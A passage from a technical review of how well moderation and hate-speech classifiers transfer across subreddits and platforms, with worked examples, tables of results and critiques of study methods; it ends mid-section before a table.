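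The last of these shows how a classifier can learn a shortcut from a real rule. Many subreddits remove complaints about their moderators, so the word "mod" predicts removal. The researchers generated 50 comments that mention moderators without criticising them, and 16 of 60 classifiers flagged every one. In 16% of subreddits, more than 90% of the comments in the data that mention "mod" had been removed, so moderators there may really dislike the subject. But half of all comments in these data had been removed, compared with about 5% normally. At the normal rate, that 90% would fall to roughly a third, and a classifier that flags every mention would usually be wrong.

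Testing a classifier on another subreddit measures more directly how far removal decisions carry over. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three language models on each of 15 subreddits, using equal numbers of removed and remaining comments, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The models averaged 76% on their own subreddit. Models trained on other subreddits averaged 69% on r/movies, 64% on the interview forum r/IAmA and 58% on r/askscience. The best of them reached 80%, 75% and 65%, respectively.

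It is hard to guess which subreddit's model will work well on another. Models trained on r/aww, a forum for cute pictures, and on r/nba were among the best on r/movies. The researchers compared subreddits by size, description and written rules, but none of these reliably predicted accuracy. On r/AskReddit, models from at least seven other subreddits did better than r/AskReddit's own model. Removals there may be so inconsistent that clearer examples from elsewhere are more useful.

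Many moderation norms carry over from one subreddit to another. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MoMoE*, combined models from seven subreddits and tested the combination on 30 others, where it reached an F1 of 0.72. Separate models for the original seven averaged 0.76 on their own communities. The two figures come from different subreddits, so they are not strictly comparable, but a gap this small would be unlikely if every community had its own idea of what to remove.

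### The limit that conflicting labels set

Where communities do disagree about a comment, a classifier that receives only the text must be wrong in one of them, as with $\lambda$ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. Suppose communities A and B post exactly the same comments equally often, but their moderators make opposite decisions about a fraction $d$ of them. The two error rates then add up to at least $d$:

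$$\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B\ge d$$

If communities A and B label a fraction $d$ of the same comments differently, a classifier that gives each comment one label has an average error of at least $d/2$ across the two communities, so its average accuracy is at most $1-d/2$. With $d=0.4$, the communities disagree on 40 of every 100 comments, and the limit is 80%. A classifier that always sides with A can be right about all 100 comments in A and 60 in B. One that sides with each community on 20 of the disputed comments can be right about 80 in each, which gives the same 80% average.

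Communities never post exactly the same comments, and this loosens the limit. Let $p_A(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ be the shares of each community's comments that consist of text $x$, and let $D$ be the set of disputed texts. The cheapest way to handle a disputed text is to be wrong about it in the community where it is rarer, so

$$\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B\ge\sum_{x\in D}\min\{p_A(x),\,p_B(x)\}$$

If "thank you so much" makes up 1% of comments in A and 0.2% in B, a disagreement about it adds only 0.2 points to the sum. Disputed texts that appear in only one of the communities add nothing, because the source can be identified from the text. This is often possible on Reddit. In Goyal and colleagues' study, a model that read a comment and the one above it identified which of seven subreddits they came from with 78% accuracy. Short, generic comments are the most likely to appear in every community,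 so disagreements about them are the hardest to avoid.

A high overall score can hide the conflict when one community is much larger. Suppose A supplies 90% of the comments in a pooled dataset and $d$ is again 0.4. The trained classifier will follow A's labels on every disputed comment, so its accuracy will be 100% in A, 60% in B and 96% overall.

At realistic removal rates, accuracy is also a poor measure of the damage. If A and B each remove 5% of comments, they can disagree about at most 10%, so the limit on average accuracy is at least 95%. If their removals don't overlap, a classifier that catches all of them must flag 10% of comments, and half of its flags will be wrong in each community. Its accuracy would still be 95%, the same as that of a program that never flags anything.

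### Telling the classifier which community it is judging

The limit disappears when the classifier also receives the community's name. "r/askscience: thank you so much" and "r/aww: thank you so much" are then different inputs, so the classifier can remove one and keep the other. The label for the same text changes between communities, which is concept shift as defined earlier, but the label for the same text and community name does not.

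A simple linear classifier given the community's name adds a constant for that community to the text's score, which only gives each community its own threshold. Suppose community A removes jokes and keeps thanks, while community B does the reverse. Jokes must then score higher than thanks in A and lower in B, but adding a constant to every score in a community can't change their order. The weight on each cue has to depend on the community. A network like BERT can do this because it processes the name and the comment together in every layer.

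Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, tested whether a BERT-based model detects rule violations better when its input includes the subreddit's name. They collected about 52,000 Reddit conversations from 3,200 subreddits, including 20,000 in which a moderator had removed the last comment and stated which rule it broke. Putting the name in front of the comment improved detection for every type of rule, and F1 for incivility rose by eight points.

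But part of the improvement came from learning how subreddits name their rules. In one example from r/classicwow, a gaming forum, a moderator removed a comment that called someone a "stupid idiot". The model classified it as harassment until it was given the subreddit's name, then correctly classified it as incivility, probably because r/classicwow has no separate rule on harassment. Of the 154 false alarms for harassment that adding subreddit names corrected, 106 were comments that moderators had removed as uncivil, so the model had correctly detected unacceptable comments but put them in the wrong category.

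Kim, Beniwal and colleagues studied a simpler task, predicting whether moderators would remove a comment at all. The first two rows compare BERT models trained separately on each subreddit with a single BERT model trained on 60 subreddits together.

| Classifier | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, one model per subreddit | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| BERT, one model for all, no names | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT, told the subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
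| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's written rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT, told only that the comment is on Reddit | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The gap between the BERT models somewhat overstates the effect of conflicting rules, because the researchers tested on 97 subreddits and the shared model had never trained on at least 37 of them. The ChatGPT results avoid this problem, because the same model answered with and without the subreddit's name. Its AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.72 when it was given the name, which suggests that it had learned something about individual subreddits before the test.

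Giving ChatGPT a subreddit's written rules helped less than giving it the subreddit's name. On r/fantasyfootball, ChatGPT's F1 was 0.32 with the name and 0.48 with the rules, while the BERT model trained on past removals reached 0.82. The BERT model had learned that phrases like "should I use" predict removal. The subreddit has a rule against separate threads about a user's own team, but someone reading that rule would not easily guess which comments moderators remove under it.

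A community's name is also useless to a classifier that knows nothing about the community. An alternative that needs no retraining is to show the classifier how moderators decided similar cases. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* with two models, Jev and Laya, that read instructions in plain language and return a choice with a probability. For Reddit comments, each model could receive the subreddit's rules and the five most similar past cases from the same subreddit. Across the benchmarks, past cases generally helped Jev pick the exact rule that a post had broken. They often changed how many posts Laya flagged without making it better at telling violations from acceptable posts.

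## Violent threats and other cases where transfer largely held

Subreddits differ on whether to remove jokes and thanks, but nearly all remove slurs and personal attacks. Threats of violence should be at least as easy to agree on, so a classifier that detects them is more likely than most to work on a new site. Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025) tested this with two datasets in *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*.

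Their own dataset, InViS, has 30,000 posts, split roughly equally between Reddit's political forums, Parler (a microblogging site popular with the American right) and incels.is, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Three people labelled each post, and a majority judged only 243 violent: 158 on Parler, 73 on the incel forum and 12 on Reddit. The other dataset, from *THREAT* by Hammer, Riegler and colleagues (2019), has about 30,000 sentences from comments on YouTube videos about religion and politics, of which 1,387 are violent.

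From each dataset, Chen and colleagues took all the violent texts and about as many random harmless ones, which gave 484 posts and 2,774 sentences. They then trained a naive Bayes classifier, one of the simplest kinds. It counts how often each word $w$ occurs in violent and in harmless texts and scores a new text $x$ by adding up the evidence from its words. With balanced classes, the score is

$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_w n_w(x)\,\log\frac{p(w\mid\text{violent})}{p(w\mid\text{harmless})}$$

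where $n_w(x)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text. A positive score means "violent".

| Tested on | Trained on | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | YouTube | 82.2% | 0.898 |
| YouTube | InViS | 72.3% | 0.795 |
| InViS | InViS | 73.6% | 0.807 |
| InViS | YouTube | 68.0% | 0.736 |

Guessing would score 0.5. On both test sets, the transferred threat classifier kept about three-quarters of the in-domain classifier's AUC advantage over guessing, whereas the BERT model in the mental-health study kept less than a third of its advantage. However, the threat classifiers' scores had less room to fall because they started at 0.81 and 0.90, compared with 0.98 for the BERT model.

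Some of the ten-point loss on YouTube may come from the smaller training set rather than the change of site. The classifier trained on YouTube learned from about 2,500 sentences, and the one trained on InViS from only 484 posts. When tested on InViS, the YouTube classifier still scored 5.6 points below the in-domain one despite its larger training set, but each score has a margin of error of about four points. Training on both datasets together gave 81.0%, almost exactly the average of the two in-domain scores weighted by dataset size, so pooling the data seems to have neither helped nor hurt.

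### Why threats are easier to transfer

Chen and colleagues conclude that the linguistic markers of violence are "sufficiently universal to enable effective cross-platform detection", but they warn against overstating the results. The case for universal markers depends on two favourable conditions.

The datasets define violence similarly, both starting from the World Health Organization's definition. Both count "I am going to kill you" as violent, even when the person who wrote it is on another continent. The YouTube labels also cover sympathy with violence and violent passages copied from scripture. Chen and colleagues exclude reports of violence, as well as calls for a government to go to war, because an ordinary user can't order an invasion.

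Such agreement is unusual. *ThreatCore* (Bruni, Bardazzi and Tesconi, 2026) rechecked posts that earlier datasets had labelled as threats, using a single definition that required an intention to announce harm. It confirmed 78% of the threats in a set of Wikipedia comments, 45% in a set from Gab and 32% in a set of tweets. It confirmed only 3% of the "judicial threats" in a Telegram dataset, because most were slogans like "Lock her up!". Those Telegram labels would be poor training data for a classifier meant for InViS.

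The other favourable condition is that most threats people find are explicit. Among the real posts that Bruni and colleagues relabelled, explicit threats outnumbered implicit ones by almost eight to one. Hammer trained a classifier on an earlier version of the YouTube data, and its strongest cues included "kill", "burn", "shoot" and "die", and pairs such as "we" with "kill" (*Automatic Detection of Hateful Comments in Online Discussion*, 2017). Wester, Øvrelid and colleagues found that adding grammatical structure and word meanings to a classifier of these comments worked no better than using words and short phrases alone (*Threat detection in online discussions*, 2016).

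Words like "kill" are part of what the label means, so they should predict it on any site. If "kill" is twenty times as common in violent texts as in harmless ones on both YouTube and Parler, it correctly adds log 20, or about 3.0, to the score on either site.

Hammer's list also has a local cue, "breivik", after the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Behring Breivik, whom some commenters praised. On a site where nobody mentions Breivik, the word doesn't affect any score. It therefore reduces accuracy less than the hashtag in the two-cue example, which was still common on the target site. A shortcut causes wrong answers only where it still occurs, although its absence leaves the classifier with less information.

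### Few violent posts, most of them from Parler

Parler supplied 65% of the violent posts in InViS but only a third of the harmless ones. A program that labelled every Parler post violent and every other post harmless would be right about 66% of the time on the balanced data. Ranking posts by site alone, with Parler first, the incel forum second and Reddit last, would give an AUC of about 0.70. The classifier did not receive the site's name, but it could learn words that were common on Parler, such as those about American politics.

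The in-domain scores of 73.6% and 0.807 may therefore come partly from the classifier recognizing Parler posts. If so, the true loss from YouTube to InViS is smaller than it looks. The transferred score might also be inflated if threats on YouTube are mostly about politics too. Drawing the harmless posts from each site in the same proportions as the violent ones would remove this cue.

The result in the other direction is more convincing. All the sentences in the YouTube test come from the same site, so telling Parler from Reddit doesn't help. The classifier trained on InViS still got 72.3% right, so it must have learned something about violent language, or at least about the subjects where it is common.

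The study doesn't show how well detection works on each of the three sites. Reddit had only 12 violent posts, all political, which is too few to train or test a classifier. The 243 positives also depend on close judgements, as the three coders reached only moderate agreement (kappa = 0.48). They disagreed about 676 posts, so at least 433 posts had one vote for "violent" but count as harmless.

### Threats in coded language

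The classifiers often missed euphemisms, references to guillotines and threats in the middle of long, otherwise peaceful posts. Extremist forums also have their own vocabulary. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) studied an incel forum and the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. On the incel forum, "going ER" means committing a mass murder of women, after the murderer Elliot Rodger. When asked to translate a post containing this phrase, the language model Llama 3.3 interpreted the phrase as extreme distress or rage.

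A classifier trained on YouTube comments has no basis for giving "ER" any weight. More context can help a large model. When it had ten posts that used a term from the incel forum, 90% of its definitions were correct, compared with 45% without any context. Llama 3.3 was worse at recognising coded terms from Stormfront than from the incel forum, where many new words share parts like "-cel" and "-maxx".

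General-purpose tools also have trouble with indirect threats. At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective detected 22% of the explicit threats in Bruni and colleagues' dataset and 0.5% of the implicit ones. A language model wrote most of the implicit threats, so the exact 0.5% figure may not hold for real posts. Still, universal markers can only help with threats that contain them, and a test set labelled by outsiders probably lacks many threats that only insiders would recognise.

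### What a moderator would see

Balanced classes make classifiers easier to compare but don't reflect how rare threats are. In InViS, 0.81% of posts are violent, or 81 in every 10,000. If the classifier were right about 72% of both violent and harmless posts, roughly its accuracy on YouTube, it would flag 58 of those 81 along with about 2,780 harmless posts. Precision would be about 2%, so a moderator would read about 49 flagged posts to find one threat. At Parler's rate of 1.56%, precision would be about 4%, and at Reddit's rate of 0.12% it would be about 0.3%.

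A stricter threshold helps only a little. If the scores for threats and harmless posts follow bell curves of equal width and the AUC is 0.795, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts raises precision to about 9%. But the classifier then catches only one threat in eight.

The rarity of violent threats is a bigger problem here than the change of site. At the prevalence in InViS, even the 82% accuracy of the in-domain YouTube classifier would give a precision below 4%. Hammer's classifier, which used pairs of words and the distance between them, missed about 10% of violent sentences and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. At the same prevalence, its precision would be about 13%.

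Accuracy also hides how unevenly the classifier trained on YouTube and tested on InViS performed on the two classes. Its average precision, recall and F1 are consistent only if it correctly classified about 89% of one class and 47% of the other. Chen and colleagues don't report which class it did better on. If the 89% was for threats, the classifier wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless posts.

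### Facebook models applied to text messages

In *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) compared Facebook posts and text messages from the same 120 Americans, who also completed questionnaires. They then used existing models, trained on other people's Facebook posts, to estimate each participant's age, gender, depression, life satisfaction and stress from each kind of text.

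The label here is each participant's depression score, so it stays the same whichever texts the model receives. The language, however, differed a great deal. People wrote about leisure and good feelings on Facebook, while their text messages were full of "ok", "you" and plans to confirm.

The table shows the correlation between the estimates and the questionnaires, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For gender, it shows accuracy instead.

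| Trait and type of model | Facebook | Text messages |
|---|---|---|
| Age, words and topics | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Gender, words and topics | 91% | 80% |
| Depression, words and topics | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Depression, RoBERTa | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Life satisfaction, words and topics | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Life satisfaction, RoBERTa | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Stress, words and topics | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Stress, RoBERTa | 0.21 | 0.23 |

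For six of the eight models, the difference between Facebook and text messages was not statistically significant. The exceptions, age and gender, were the two traits that the models estimated well on Facebook.

With only 120 people, the study could easily have missed real losses for the other traits. A correlation of 0.25 has a margin of error of about 0.17, and correlations below 0.18 are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The RoBERTa model of depression may have lost most of its accuracy on text messages without the test detecting it. The stress models seem to have kept their accuracy, which was already low.

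Liu and colleagues also trained new models on the 120 participants, and some scored higher on the other channel than on the one they were trained on. For stress, a model trained on text messages reached 0.12 on text messages and 0.38 on Facebook. One likely reason is that the within-channel tests kept the person being tested out of the training data, while the cross-channel tests apparently did not. A model trained on a person's stress score can predict it on the other channel just by recognising that person's habits, so these results are weak evidence of transfer.

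The losses for age and gender may also be due at least partly to the amount of text rather than the channel. The median participant supplied 12,800 words from Facebook but 3,600 from text messages, and estimates from less text are noisier. Cutting each person's Facebook text to the word count of their messages would show how much of the loss comes from length.

### Deletion debates on Wikimedia sites

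Wikipedia and its sister sites share software and many customs, and editors on all of them debate whether to delete pages. *Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) trained models to predict whether a debate would end in "keep" or "delete", and tested each model on debates from the other sites. It treated debates about Wikidata's entries and about its properties (the fields used to describe an entry) as separate datasets. The table shows F1 scores.

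| Trained on | Wikipedia | Wikidata entries | Wikidata properties | Wikinews | Wikiquote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Wikidata entries | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Wikidata properties | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Wikinews | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Wikiquote | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke see signs of generalisation across the sites, but the results are mixed. On Wikidata entries, the model trained on Wikidata properties worked almost as well as the model trained on those entries, while the Wikipedia model scored less than half as high. Only the model trained on Wikiquote worked on that site. The Wikinews results mean little because they come from just 63 training debates and 19 test debates.

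The successes are also less impressive than they look, because the models' input included the editors' votes. Editors usually begin a comment with a word like "Keep" or "Delete", and a model could do well by counting these. The failures on Wikiquote are therefore surprising. With an F1 of 0.07 or less, the models probably gave nearly every debate the same wrong label, or something went wrong when the researchers reduced each site's outcomes to two. The researchers also ran tests with the votes hidden, but only within each site. Hiding the votes in the tests between sites would show whether models that rely on the arguments alone can transfer.

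### A stress detector trained on its target

In *StressRoBERTa*, Alqahtani, Kayi and Diab (2025) describe their result as transfer from Reddit to Twitter. They continued RoBERTa's pretraining on 108 million words by Reddit users who had reported depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. The resulting model reached an F1 of 82% at detecting tweets in which people disclose chronic stress.

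But the Reddit posts had no stress labels. The model learned to detect stress from 2,936 labelled tweets in the same dataset as the test tweets, so this tested the classifier in-domain. Plain RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the same tweets without the Reddit posts, scored 81%. The test set has only 839 tweets, and Alqahtani and colleagues note that they have not yet checked the improvement over several training runs.

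The study shows that tweets are long enough for a classifier to recognise stress when the labels are about stress, although it does not show that a stress classifier trained on one site works on another. The length of tweets alone is therefore a poor explanation for the near-chance stress scores on Twitter in the mental-health study.

### Different cues on the same pair of sites

The threat and Facebook studies differ from the failures in many ways at once. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) varied only the classifier's input. They trained models to tell optimistic posts about Bitcoin from pessimistic ones on StockTwits, a social network for investors, then tested them on tweets about Bitcoin. Some models received only the text, some only the emojis and some both. The classes were balanced, so guessing would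 give 50% accuracy.

| Model | Input | Accuracy on StockTwits | Accuracy on Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts | Text | 83.1% | 64.0% |
| | Emojis | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| | Both | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| ByT5 | Text | 78.3% | 57.4% |
| | Emojis | 74.9% | 69.0% |
| | Both | 83.3% | 68.6% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Text | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| | Emojis | 71.8% | 71.4% |
| | Both | 79.1% | 76.9% |

The word-count model scored nine points higher with text than with emojis on StockTwits, but six points lower on Twitter. A developer who tested only on StockTwits would have chosen the wrong input for Twitter. Emojis mostly kept their meaning across the two sites. Weighted by frequency, about 8% switched between mainly optimistic and mainly pessimistic. XLM-RoBERTa lost little even with text alone, so words can transfer too, depending on what a model learns from them.

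StockTwits users tag their own posts, whereas GPT-5 labelled the tweets. This difference in labelling could explain part of every loss, but the emoji models lost at most six points despite it.

Together with the threat study, this shows that a classifier can still work after moving to another site. Successful transfer doesn't require a large pretrained model, since naive Bayes achieved it with a few hundred posts. The Facebook models of age and gender also remained useful on text messages, despite a large difference in everyday vocabulary.

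In the clearest successes, the label meant nearly the same thing in both datasets, and the classifier could use cues closely tied to that meaning. This was also true of detectors of AI-written posts that were applied across sites when the method of generating the text didn't change. Those detectors had a starting AUC of 0.97, so transfer can hold even when the starting score is high.

The threat datasets have both shared definitions and explicit words, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the transfer. Relabelling the YouTube sentences under Chen and colleagues' exact rules, then scoring explicit and coded threats separately, would help to answer this.

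## Training for transfer before the new site is seen

The emoji experiment suggests that developers can improve transfer by changing what a classifier learns from, even without posts from the new site. The methods in this section use only source data, and nearly all of their tests concern hate speech. (The next section covers methods that also use posts from the target.)

### Pooling datasets

The simplest method is to train on several sources at once. In the two-cue example, the classifier relied on a hashtag that matched the label in 95% of posts on the source site. If the training data also includes equal numbers of posts from two other sites where the hashtag is uninformative, the hashtag matches the label in (95 + 50 + 50)/3 = 65% of the pooled posts, and its weight falls from 2.94 to log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. This is less than meaning's weight of 0.85, so meaning now determines each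 prediction, and accuracy on another site where the hashtag is uninformative rises from 50% to 70%. With only one extra site, the hashtag's weight would be 0.97 and it would still determine every prediction.

In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023), Antypas and Camacho-Collados pooled thirteen hate-speech datasets. They kept only English tweets, removed near-duplicates and reduced the labels to "hate" and "not hate", which left 83,230 tweets. To separate the effect of variety from that of size, they trained each model separately on the best single dataset, an equally large sample of the pool, and the whole pool. The table shows macro-F1 in percent, first averaged over twelve of the datasets' test sets and then on a small new test set.

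| Model | Tweets in single dataset | Single dataset | Pooled sample of the same size | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2,099 | 57.2 / 50.7 | 61.4 / 60.9 | 67.9 / 50.7 |
| RoBERTa | 1,147 | 60.1 / 53.8 | 62.8 / 78.3 | 69.7 / 56.2 |
| TimeLMs (RoBERTa with further pretraining on tweets) | 1,147 | 61.0 / 59.3 | 64.0 / 70.6 | 70.7 / 63.7 |
| BERTweet (pretrained on tweets) | 5,291 | 58.3 / 58.6 | 68.6 / 69.2 | 70.1 / 61.0 |

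On average, both variety and size help. For the three models with small samples, variety adds three or four points and the rest of the pool adds six or seven. For BERTweet, whose sample was larger, variety adds ten points and the other 53,000 tweets add less than two. Some of the apparent benefit of variety may come from class balance, because the pooled samples had equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets and the single datasets did not.

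These averages provide little evidence about transfer, though, because the pool contains training tweets from all twelve datasets, which makes their test sets in-domain for the pooled models. Only the new test set measures transfer, and it has just 171 tweets, 20 of which were judged hateful by one annotator. On that set, training on the whole pool beat training on the single dataset by at most 4.4 points. The balanced samples beat the whole pool by seven to 22 points, which may be a threshold effect, since only 29% of the pool's tweets are hateful.

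A better test would be to train on all but one of the pooled datasets, then test on the one left out. Hays and colleagues did this with Twitter bot datasets, and their models were still barely better than guessing on six of the ten.

Pooling corrected some obvious errors. For example, a model trained only on HateXplain classified a friendly birthday greeting containing two sexist slurs as sexism, but the pooled model did not.

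### Hiding the site from the classifier

A network trained on pooled data can still learn to recognise each site and use the hashtag only where it works. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by removing whatever reveals the site. A feature network $f$ turns each post into a list of numbers, a classifier $c$ predicts the label from them, and a site predictor $d$ guesses which site the post came from:

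$$\min_{f,\,c}\;\max_{d}\;\;L_{\text{label}}(f,c)-\mu\,L_{\text{site}}(f,d)$$

$L_{\text{label}}$ is the penalty for wrong labels, $L_{\text{site}}$ is the penalty for wrong guesses about the site, and $\mu$ sets the weight on hiding the site. Training adjusts the site predictor to lower $L_{\text{site}}$, and adjusts the feature network to raise it while keeping the label easy to predict. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a layer passes the features forward unchanged but reverses the sign of the training signal on its way back, so ordinary training can update both networks at once. That version needed unlabelled examples from the target, but the objective also works with several labelled sources and no target examples.

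Hiding the site can erase useful information when the classes occur at different rates. Suppose half the posts on site A are hateful and one in twenty on site B. If the features separate hateful posts from harmless ones perfectly, they also give away the site, because guessing A for every hateful post and B for every harmless one is right 72.5% of the time. To hide the site completely, the features must have the same distribution on both sites. Any classifier that uses them then flags the same share of posts, $r$, on both. Its error rate on a site is at least the gap between the share it flags and the share that is hateful, so

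$$\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B\;\ge\;|r-0.50|+|r-0.05|\;\ge\;0.45$$

The same argument applies to any two class rates. Two of the datasets in the next experiment are 20% and 57% hateful, so completely hiding which dataset a post came from would make the classifier's error rates on the two add up to at least 37 percentage points. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) proves a similar limit for training on several sources.

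*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows with a small example that equal class rates don't guarantee success either. The source inputs are numbers between −1 and 0, the target inputs are numbers between 1 and 2, and inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 belong to the positive class, so one rule classifies both sets correctly. Adding one to every source number and subtracting one from every target number makes both sets fill the range from 0 to 1. The numbers then no longer reveal the site, but the positive class is the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. A classifier that is perfect on the transformed source is wrong about every target example.

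Two methods have been proposed to limit the damage from unequal class rates. *Representation via Representations* (2020) describes matching the features across sites within each class, so that a difference in class rates no longer reveals the site. *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization* (2019) proposes removing information about the site from the features only as far as this doesn't reduce accuracy.

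### Cues that should hold on every site

Developers can also direct a classifier towards cues that they expect to hold on every site, as speech-act training does for hostile conversations. Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2023) chose sentiment and aggression in *PEACE*. They call these cues causal because they expect hateful posts to be negative and aggressive on any site.

PEACE uses two existing RoBERTa models, one trained to recognise sentiment and the other aggression, without changing them. Each model gives every word in a post an attention score, a rough measure of how much the word contributes to the model's summary of the post. A small network combines the two scores into one weight per word. A third RoBERTa, the hate detector, multiplies its representation of each word by that weight before classifying the post.

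Sheth and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time and tested on all five. The table compares PEACE with HateBERT, a version of BERT further pretrained on posts from banned Reddit communities. It shows macro-F1 on the training dataset's own test posts, then the average over the other four.

| Trained on | HateBERT | PEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, Reddit and YouTube | 0.96 / 0.62 | 0.95 / 0.67 |
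| Gab | 0.84 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Reddit | 0.88 / 0.59 | 0.88 / 0.67 |
| Wikipedia | 0.95 / 0.68 | 0.97 / 0.71 |
| Facebook | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.78 / 0.75 |

PEACE's reported cross-platform gain over other hate-speech detectors is 3% to 6%, depending on the source. For three of the five training sources, it still scores 21 to 28 points lower on other datasets than on the one it was trained on. When trained on Gab or Facebook, it loses only three or four points, but its in-domain scores are also lower for those two sources, and on Gab its in-domain score is eight points below HateBERT's.

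The comparison with plain RoBERTa covers only models trained on Reddit and Gab. Leaving out both cues lowered the scores by 5% to 13%, and aggression was usually the more useful cue. But the aggression model was already trained on labelled social media posts, and aggression is close to hate speech, so part of the gain may come from the extra training data. Training plain RoBERTa on those posts first would show how much the word weights add.

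PEACE made more errors on offensive Facebook comments than on violent ones. In one offensive comment, a user asks why young male migrants aren't fighting for their own countries. The comment contains no insult or threat, so the aggression model has little to detect.

CADET, a later system from the Zhao team that compared hate speech across platforms, tries to address this weakness. It splits RoBERTa's summary of a post into parts meant to represent the writer's motivation, the group attacked, the style (explicit or implicit) and the surroundings, such as the platform. It predicts hate from the motivation part alone. Adversaries like the site predictor above try to recover the surroundings from the other parts. Training also penalises CADET if flipping the style changes its prediction.

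The researchers trained CADET on explicit hate and tested it on implicit hate in each of four datasets, then did the reverse. Its average F1 was 0.82 on implicit hate and about 0.9 on explicit hate. Plain RoBERTa averaged 0.60 and 0.74. PEACE averaged 0.67 and 0.66, so it did worse than plain RoBERTa on explicit hate.

CADET's advantage is probably smaller than these averages suggest. On implicit hate in AbuseEval, a Twitter dataset, RoBERTa had a recall of 100% and a precision of 14%. By the dataset's statistics, about 14% of those test posts should be hateful, so RoBERTa must have labelled nearly everything hateful. A model trained on slurs and open insults should miss subtle hate, not flag harmless posts, so something may have gone wrong with the plain models' training or threshold.

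In another, more convincing test, GPT-4 rewrote explicit hateful tweets in an implicit style, and people kept the 375 versions that preserved the meaning. CADET reached a macro-F1 of 0.76 on these, compared with 0.63 for PEACE and 0.56 for HateBERT. But none of these tests involved training on one site and testing on another, so they show only transfer between styles.

### Breaking the label into questions

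Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, never ask a model whether a post is hate speech. They give a large language model ten narrower questions, each in a separate prompt with a short explanation and a few examples:

1. Does the post target someone for a protected characteristic, such as race or religion?
2. Is it hostile or derogatory?
3. Does it contain a slur?
4. Does it dehumanise or vilify the group?
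5. Does it blame the group for society's problems?
6. Does it call for discrimination or exclusion?
7. Does it threaten harm or wish for it?
8. Does it encourage or justify violence?
9. Does the writer endorse the message, or only quote or mock it?
10. Would a reasonable member of the group feel attacked?

The answers form a list of ten ones and zeros. A decision tree trained on the source's labels uses this list to classify the post. For example, one tree classified a song lyric containing slurs as not hateful because the language model judged that the writer was only quoting. The tree never receives the post itself, so a hashtag can affect the classification only by changing an answer.

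The researchers trained on three datasets and tested on five. The table gives the AUC on test posts from the training dataset, then the average AUC over the other four datasets. Both Gemma 3 columns use the 27-billion-parameter version.

| Trained on | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Gemma 3, fine-tuned | Gemma 3, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.872 / 0.738 | 0.913 / 0.889 | 0.846 / 0.870 |
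| HateXplain | 0.873 / 0.709 | 0.915 / 0.864 | 0.837 / 0.883 |
| Stormfront | 0.890 / 0.751 | 0.950 / 0.862 | 0.900 / 0.846 |

The checklist and fine-tuned Gemma both transfer far better than fine-tuned RoBERTa, so most of the gain comes from the larger language model. Across eight language models and three training datasets, the checklist had a higher average AUC on other datasets than fine-tuning in only eight of 24 comparisons. These were five of the eight comparisons with HateXplain as the training data, three of the eight with Stormfront, and none with Measuring Hate Speech, the largest and most varied of the three datasets. The checklist therefore seems most useful when the source data are narrow. Fine-tuned Mistral with 24 billion parameters fell from an AUC of 0.924 on HateXplain to an average of 0.658 elsewhere, while its checklist version averaged 0.901.

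Girón and colleagues emphasise a different measure, relative AUC, which divides AUC on the target by AUC on the source. The checklist usually does better on this measure, partly because its scores on the source are lower. The highest relative AUC in the study, 194%, belongs to a DeBERTa classifier whose AUCs, 0.15 on its own dataset and 0.29 on the others, are both much worse than guessing.

The checklist worked better than asking the same language model directly whether a post is hate speech. With the 24-billion-parameter Mistral, AUC on HateXplain rose from 0.625 to 0.802. But the tree had learned from labels in other datasets and the direct question used no labels, so the checklist's questions alone may not explain the whole gain. The method needs ten model calls per post, which took Gemma 2.7 seconds on the team's hardware.

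### Training posts written by language models

Real datasets contain few posts about some groups. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fills these gaps with synthetic posts. Eight language models wrote short passages in the voices of 2,285 invented characters, expressing positive or negative views about each of 34 groups. Four of those models and two moderation tools then voted on whether each passage was hateful. From 791,283 passages, the researchers selected 67,452, half of them hateful and spread almost evenly over the groups.

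They tested classifiers on four outside benchmarks. The table gives F1 in percent. The pooled RoBERTa is the TimeLMs model that Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained on thirteen datasets.

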